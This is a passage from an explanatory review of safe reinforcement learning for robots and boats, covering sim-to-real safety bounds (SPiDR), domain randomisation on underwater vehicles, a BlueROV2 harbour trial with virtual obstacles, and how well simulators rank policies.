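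The layer also treats obstacles as stationary. Its condition accounts for how the robot's own movement changes its distance to an obstacle, but not for a person or another boat approaching. Marzari and colleagues list dynamic environments as future work.

Finally, the robot has to move as the equations predict. A slow wheeled robot on a flat floor roughly does, since it can stop almost at once, but a boat coasts and its propellers take time to reverse. The published equations for the aquatic drone include thrust, buoyancy and drag, but no current.

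A steady current would eat into the safety margin. Suppose d is 2 m, α is 1 per second, and a current pushes the boat towards a rock at 0.3 m per second while the policy also tries to approach it. The layer does not know about the current, but it measures the shrinking distance and orders the boat to back away once it crosses the boundary. The boat comes to rest when it is reversing at 0.3 m per second, which happens where

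$$D^2 - 2^2 = -0.6\,D$$

The solution is D = 1.72 m, so the boat settles 28 cm inside the margin. A designer could allow for this by making the margin larger. But if the boat cannot reverse that fast, it drifts onto the rock.

The simulated water included drift and other disturbances, and the corrected drone had no collisions there, so the layer tolerated some error in its motion model. It is unknown whether it would tolerate the errors on a real lake, because the team measured the aquatic drone's performance only in simulation. Their overview lists rigorous testing in real-world settings among their current and future work.

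## From simulated safety to physical robots

No simulator reproduces a robot's physical motion exactly, so a policy that stays within its safety budget in simulation may exceed it on the robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the possible excess in terms of the size of the mismatch between simulated and real motion.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated one

In simplified notation, the bound is

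$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

C_real and C_sim are the policy's expected discounted costs on the physical robot and in the simulators. D is the average distance between the simulator's next state and the real next state, taken over the states and actions that occur in simulation. If the next state is partly random, D uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the distribution of real ones. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state.

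An error of D in one step can change the future cost by up to L times D. The robot makes such an error at every step, and the discount weights on these errors sum to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, this sum is 99, so with L at 1 and an average error of 0.01, the errors raise the cost by at most 0.99. A policy with a simulated cost of 4 would then certainly meet a budget of 5 on the robot, while one with a cost of 4.5 might not.

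A Lipschitz constant L of 1 is optimistic for a boat among rocks. If a shift of 1 cm decides whether the boat clears a rock or hits it at a cost of 1, L is at least 100 per metre, and a mismatch of 1 cm per step adds a term of 99 to the bound. When the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is nearly useless. It is more useful when the cost rises gradually as the robot approaches danger.

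### Training across many simulators

Designers seldom know exactly how a simulator differs from the physical world, since measuring the difference requires data from the robot. Many use domain randomisation instead, hoping that a policy that works in many slightly different simulators will also work on the robot.

Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024), in *Learning to Swim*, tried it on CUREE, an underwater vehicle of about 23 kg with six thrusters. Researchers often add sensors to such vehicles, which changes their volume and moves the centre of buoyancy, the point where the water's upward push acts. The team trained three PPO policies to reach and hold a position: one with fixed values, one with small random changes (up to 0.25 m in the centre of buoyancy and about 1.5 litres in volume) and one with changes twice as large. They tested all three in simulation, first on the standard vehicle and then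 on one with 1.5 litres less volume and its centre of buoyancy 0.2 m ahead of its centre of mass.

| Mean squared error | No randomisation | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vehicle, angle | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Standard vehicle, position | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| Altered vehicle, angle | 0.401 | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Altered vehicle, position | 0.108 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

Small randomisation during training halved the angular error on the altered vehicle, but doubling the randomisation lost most of the improvement in position accuracy. Cai and colleagues suspect that the policy learns a single compromise for all the vehicles it trains on, which becomes too cautious as the vehicles grow more varied. They ran the policy trained with small randomisation on the physical vehicle, which carried sensors whose effect on its balance nobody had measured. When a person dragged the vehicle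 aside with a stick in a test tank, it returned to its position.

That trial measured how well the vehicle held its position and set no budget for unsafe events. Adding a safety budget creates a further difficulty, because domain randomisation normally applies it to the average over all the simulators. Suppose a boat trains in weak currents half the time and strong currents the other half, and its policy causes 0 unsafe events per trip in weak currents and 8 in strong ones. The average of 4 meets a budget of 5, but on a river with a strong current the boat would exceed that budget by 60% on every trip.

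Simulators that all err in the same direction can also be a cause, even when each is close to reality. As and colleagues construct an example of this in which a robot chooses once between two actions. Either action may lead to a risky state, where the robot collects a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a harmless state with neither. The table uses a probability error of five percentage points and a discount factor of 0.99.

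| Action | Chance of the risky state in simulation | Simulated cost | Chance in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 54.5 | 60% | 59.4 |
| Second | 50% | 49.5 | 55% | 54.5 |

With a budget of 54.5, both actions look safe in simulation, and the learner picks the first because it earns more, but only the second is safe in reality. Training on more of these simulators, or weighting them differently, would not change that choice.

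### Penalising disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a charge for uncertainty to the cost. During training, the program advances the robot in one randomised simulator as usual. It also tries the same action from the same state in n others and measures how widely their predictions spread:

$$\tilde c = c + \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big)$$

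Here s′ with indices i and j is component j of the next state in simulator i, such as the boat's position or speed, and κ is a weight the designer chooses. If three simulators predict that a boat will move 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 m, the variance is 0.00027. If they predict 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 m, it is 0.027, which is 100 times as large. A constrained learning method then keeps the enlarged cost within the original budget, so the policy has to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on details the designer does not know.

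The rest of the training stays the same, and little extra computation is needed. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the policies within the safety limit, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

Another option is to train with a stricter budget and leave the cost unchanged. On a physical race car, a policy trained with a budget of zero still broke the limit. The learning algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero budget during training, much as PPOLag did almost nothing in most of the zero-budget Doom tasks. A stricter budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulators agree.

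### A race car and a four-legged robot

The race car, a fast remote-controlled model, had to reach a target among three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted more than a light touch, and each time step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The second robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each time step when any joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme positions can make the legs strike each other.

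The team trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it in both settings. The paper reports the measured costs only in plots.

SPiDR's caution did not make the car worse at its task. Its policy drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target as often as the policy trained with domain randomisation. On the Go1, the two methods' policies lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the robot.

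RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertain dynamics, followed the commands in only 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR's policies never fell. A rate of 12% cannot come from ten trials, but it would fit 6 out of 50, or ten trials for each of five training seeds. If SPiDR also had 50 independent trials, its record would still be consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 6%. The comparison somewhat favours SPiDR because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which As and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining the two. Falls also do not count towards the Go1's budget.

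The paper calls the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that the policy needs no experience on the robot. That term fits the policy better than the choice of κ, because the recommended procedure starts on the robot with a large weight and lowers it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. The car was tested with weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 it met the limit and still reached the target. The first run is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, and judging that requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

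### What the safety theorem assumes

The paper proves that any policy that meets the budget with the enlarged cost also meets it on the real robot. The proof assumes that some policy can meet the budget with the enlarged cost, that future cost changes smoothly with the state, and that the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest mismatch between any of the simulators and the real robot.

Computing that worst mismatch requires data from the robot, so the algorithm uses the variance instead. A second theorem justifies this substitution if, in addition, the real robot's motion is close to the mixture of motions that the randomised simulators produce and the simulators disagree by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Even then, the variance covers only part of the possible mismatch. The bound has other terms, including one for simulator errors that no amount of sampling removes.

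These conditions matter on water because, if every simulator leaves out the current, they may all predict that a boat will go straight. The variance between their predictions is then close to zero and adds almost no penalty, even though every prediction is wrong. Roche and colleagues' underwater vehicle illustrates the danger, since randomising its volume and balance did not make up for missing drag forces.

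SPiDR can tolerate some missing physics. In a simulation-only version of the race-car task, the team trained policies with a simple steering model that ignored tyre forces, then tested them with a model that included those forces. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget. Tyre forces may have mattered most in fast turns, where the simpler simulators' predictions already differed. But a steady current could push a boat off course even where all the simulators' predictions match.

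### Disturbing the robot's own actions

Randomising a simulator requires a list of what might vary. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) avoids the need for this list by adding random noise to the robot's commands during training. The noise makes commands have unexpected effects, as a heavier robot or a slippery floor would.

Their method uses two policies. The *guide* learns to move around safely in a training environment, without any goal. The *student* then learns the task in a new environment whose physics may differ. In each episode, the student chooses the actions until the first cost occurs, and the guide takes over for the rest. This could limit the harm when the cost comes from entering a hazardous zone that the robot can leave, but the guide would take over too late for a boat that sinks on its first impact.

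The paper's theorem gives conditions under which a guide trained in one environment is also safe in another with different physics. It assumes that the actions are the same in both environments, that the guide's sensors still capture everything relevant to safety, and that the range of possible new physics is bounded. Then, for some distance δ, any guide that is safe under all physics within δ of the training environment is also safe in the new one. The theorem does not guarantee that such a guide exists. If δ is large, the only guide that meets this condition may be one that stays still, which would teach the student nothing.

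The theorem also doesn't give the amount of noise needed to cover a given δ, so the team tested several amounts. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with one, five and eight hazard zones respectively. The third task also had eight movable vases. They varied the robot's mass and friction from half to one and a half times normal, using eight values for each, and evaluated the guides in all 64 combinations. The table shows the expected cost in the worst combination.

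| Noise weight in training | 1 hazard (budget 5) | 5 hazards (budget 8) | 8 hazards and 8 vases (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

A weight of 0.29 made a very unsafe guide safe in the easiest task but made the guide worse in the hardest. Only one of the nine guides in the table met its budget in the worst combination. Zubia and colleagues warn against using these figures to decide which weight is best, because the figures come from a single batch of guides and another batch might give a different pattern.

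A robust guide can still help a student even when the guide exceeds its own cost budget. In the task with five hazards, the robot had one and a half times its normal mass and half its normal friction. A student with the guide trained at a weight of 0.29 had almost no excess cost in its first round of training compared with one learning from scratch. In other cases, a guide that was robust on its own was a poor teacher under the worst physics. All of these experiments were in simulation.

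### An underwater vehicle crosses a field of obstacles

*Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* takes a policy trained in simulation and runs it at sea on the BlueROV2, a relatively cheap underwater robot that many laboratories use. The robot has to cross a rectangular area at a constant depth, avoid about ten fixed obstacles, and leave through a gate on the far side.

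The PPO policy takes 84 numbers as input, including the distance and direction to the gate, a grid marking which nearby paths an obstacle blocks, and the distances to the area's edges. It chooses among seven changes of heading, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. It receives rewards for progress and a penalty for colliding or leaving the area, either of which ends the episode.

Although the paper's conclusion refers to training in a "3D environment", the policy almost certainly learned in a much simpler two-dimensional simulator. The published equations turn the vehicle instantly and move it forward by a fixed distance:

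$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta d \cos\theta_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \Delta d \sin\theta_{t+1}$$

They leave out depth, inertia, drag and current, and the vehicle cannot slow down. The team also used a 2D Python program to place the obstacles for its tests. It used Unity to display a model of the harbour during the sea trials, but does not mention Unity when describing the training.

During training, the success rate averaged about 74%. The team then compared the final policy with the dynamic window approach on the same 100 random layouts of ten obstacles. The dynamic window approach is a classical planner that scores a set of possible moves and picks the best.

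| Method | Reached the gate | Collided | Left the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Classical planner | 8% | 76% | 16% |

The planner is a weak baseline. It rejects any move predicted to end too close to an obstacle, yet it collided in three quarters of the episodes with stationary obstacles. As published, it checks only the end point of each move, so it could pass through an obstacle on the way. The paper also doesn't give the weights in the planner's scoring formula, which strongly affect its behavior.

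PPO's most common failure was leaving the area, which the paper attributes to wide detours around obstacles. The inputs may also be a cause, because the published formula for the gate's direction keeps only the size of the angle. A gate 30 degrees to the left and one 30 degrees to the right produce the same number, so the policy would have to work out which side the gate is on from the distances to the edges.

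### Why 74% became 55%

The paper offers several explanations for the drop, one of which is that a policy with a true success rate of around 70% could reasonably score lower on a small number of test episodes. With 100 independent episodes, the standard error at a true rate of 70% is about 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% is more than three standard errors below it. The probability of 55 or fewer successes is about 0.1%, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

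The paper also notes that the training average includes early episodes, when the policy was still exploring. The success rate started near zero, so these episodes can only have lowered the average, and leaving them out would widen the gap. Consistent with this, the median success rate over training, 74.5%, was slightly above the mean.

Their other two explanations are more plausible. The test layouts may have been harder, since the paper describes the training area in one place as having ten obstacles and in another as having up to ten. The policy also chose its actions partly at random in training but always took its highest-rated action in the test. If two situations produce the same inputs, a policy that always acts the same way can repeat a mistake that a random choice would sometimes avoid. Running the final policy both ways on several thousand new layouts would separate these effects,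 and would take little time in such a simple simulator.

Whatever the cause, the vehicle failed in 45% of test episodes in still water. A policy that learns from richer sensors can fail even more often when the surroundings change. In *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Shafer and Gal (2026) trained such a policy on camera and sonar images in the HoloOcean simulator. It reached familiar goals almost every time but only 2 of 20 goals behind an unfamiliar side of a cylinder.

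### Virtual rocks in the harbour of Marseille

For the sea trials, the team built a 3D model of part of the Pointe Rouge harbour from photographs and loaded it into Unity. An acoustic system estimated the physical vehicle's position, and Unity moved a virtual copy of the vehicle to match. The policy received the estimated position and heading, along with the distances to obstacles, and sent commands to the vehicle through a cable.

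To protect the BlueROV2 from collisions, the team had it steer around rocks that existed only in the Unity model. *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* reports that the vehicle consistently headed for its target and followed paths broadly similar to the simulated ones, but gives no number of trials, success rate or measured deviation. The TurtleBot3 trial of the correction layer did produce success and collision rates.

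The harbour trial is evidence that the policy can steer a vehicle with real inertia and thrusters, neither of which its training simulator included. The trial did not test obstacle detection, because the computer already had the obstacles' positions. To avoid a physical rock in murky water, the vehicle would first have to detect it with sonar or a camera, and such sensors are left to future work.

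Position errors could also hide a virtual collision. Suppose the acoustic system places the vehicle half a metre to the left of its true position, an error within the system's stated sub-metre accuracy. If the vehicle passes to the left of a virtual rock with an estimated gap of 40 cm, its true path goes through the rock's position. Unity still shows a safe pass, because it draws the vehicle at the estimated position. Measuring the true path independently would reveal such cases without putting the vehicle at risk.

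### Whether simulation picks the better policy

A simulator can give inaccurate success rates and still be useful for choosing between policies, if the policy that scores better in simulation also does better on the robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether this holds for Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, in *Sim2Real Predictivity*.

They trained nine navigation policies in Habitat with a version of PPO, varying the camera input and the training conditions. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory in three arrangements and scanned each one to make a virtual copy. Each policy made 45 runs in the virtual copies and 45 runs of the same trips on a physical LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for 810 runs in total.

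The linear correlation between simulated and physical success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results on the robot varied widely.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall, and the policies learned to use this to take shortcuts. The physical robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues note that the same sliding is common in video game engines, where it makes characters easier to control.

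The table shows the effect on five of the nine policies. The score is success multiplied by path efficiency, so a robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary gets 0.5.

| Policy's camera input and training | Physical robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, motion noise, no sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth, sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
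| Colour, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour, sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour, motion noise, no sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With sliding switched off and no motion noise in the test simulator, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. The number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order by efficiency score fell from nine to five out of 36. The team chose these settings from 22 combinations by comparing the same nine policies, so the correlation for new policies would probably be somewhat lower. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scans. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the virtual rooms reduced it by 23%.

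Sliding could cause the same trouble in the aquatic caves. A simulated vehicle there could increase its reward by scraping along a wall at full speed, but a physical vehicle doing so might snag or break a propeller. A policy cannot exploit sliding in the 2021 benchmark because the first crash ends the episode.

### Correlation and the order of policies

A high correlation between simulated and physical success rates does not guarantee that the best policy in simulation is also the best on the physical robot. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of physical trials and in 70%, 72% and 30% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.99, but the second-best physical policy ranks first in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the ordinary correlation is also unstable when policies have similar physical success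 rates, which is often when researchers most need help choosing between them.

Several recent papers therefore add a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains it, one looks for the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of a given policy and takes the largest physical gap among them. The measure is the average of these gaps over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{j\ \text{misordered with}\ i} |x_i - x_j|$$

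Here x is the physical score, and a policy with no misordered partner contributes zero. In the example, the first two policies each contribute 0.05 and the third contributes zero, so the result is 0.033. The value is low because choosing the second policy instead of the first would lower the success rate by only five percentage points.

Recent correlations between simulated and real performance are much higher than Habitat's original 0.18. *EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for navigation in scenes reconstructed from mobile-device recordings. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 physical trials from another project and found a correlation of 0.96. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer physical trials, the correlation was positive but less certain.

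*DREAM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 or higher on two robot-arm tasks, with all policies ranked correctly. It compared only three policies, though, and a random guess would rank three correctly one time in six. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) ran a single policy through 20 matching episodes on a simulated and a physical humanoid, and the distances by which it missed its goals on the two had a correlation of 0.935. This is evidence that episodes that are hard in simulation are also hard on the physical robot, but a test of one policy can't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

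The direction of a simulator's error also matters for safety. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below physical success. *GASE* (2026) also found lower success in simulation for a navigation task and attributes this to the simulator's stricter collisions. Such simulators underestimate physical success, whereas Habitat with sliding overestimates it. A designer who relies on a simulator that underestimates success is more likely to reject a good policy than to accept a bad one.

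In the BARN Challenge, teams compete to steer a ground robot through dense obstacles, first in simulation and then on physical courses. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) reports that the team with the best simulated score also won the physical final. A year earlier, one returning team's simulated score had fallen because the team had concentrated on the gap between simulation and the physical robot, according to *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023).

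Most of these comparisons measure success, but a successful episode can include collisions. Kadian and colleagues allowed a robot up to 40 collisions in an episode and still counted it as successful if it reached the goal. A simulator might therefore rank policies correctly by success but wrongly by collisions. To find out, researchers would have to compare collision rates directly, which takes many more physical runs.

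The robots in these comparisons also worked on land, mostly in simulated copies of the rooms where the physical tests took place. The closest evidence for water is Roche and colleagues' test with added weight. Two policies kept nearly all their reward in simulation, but only one of them worked in the tank.
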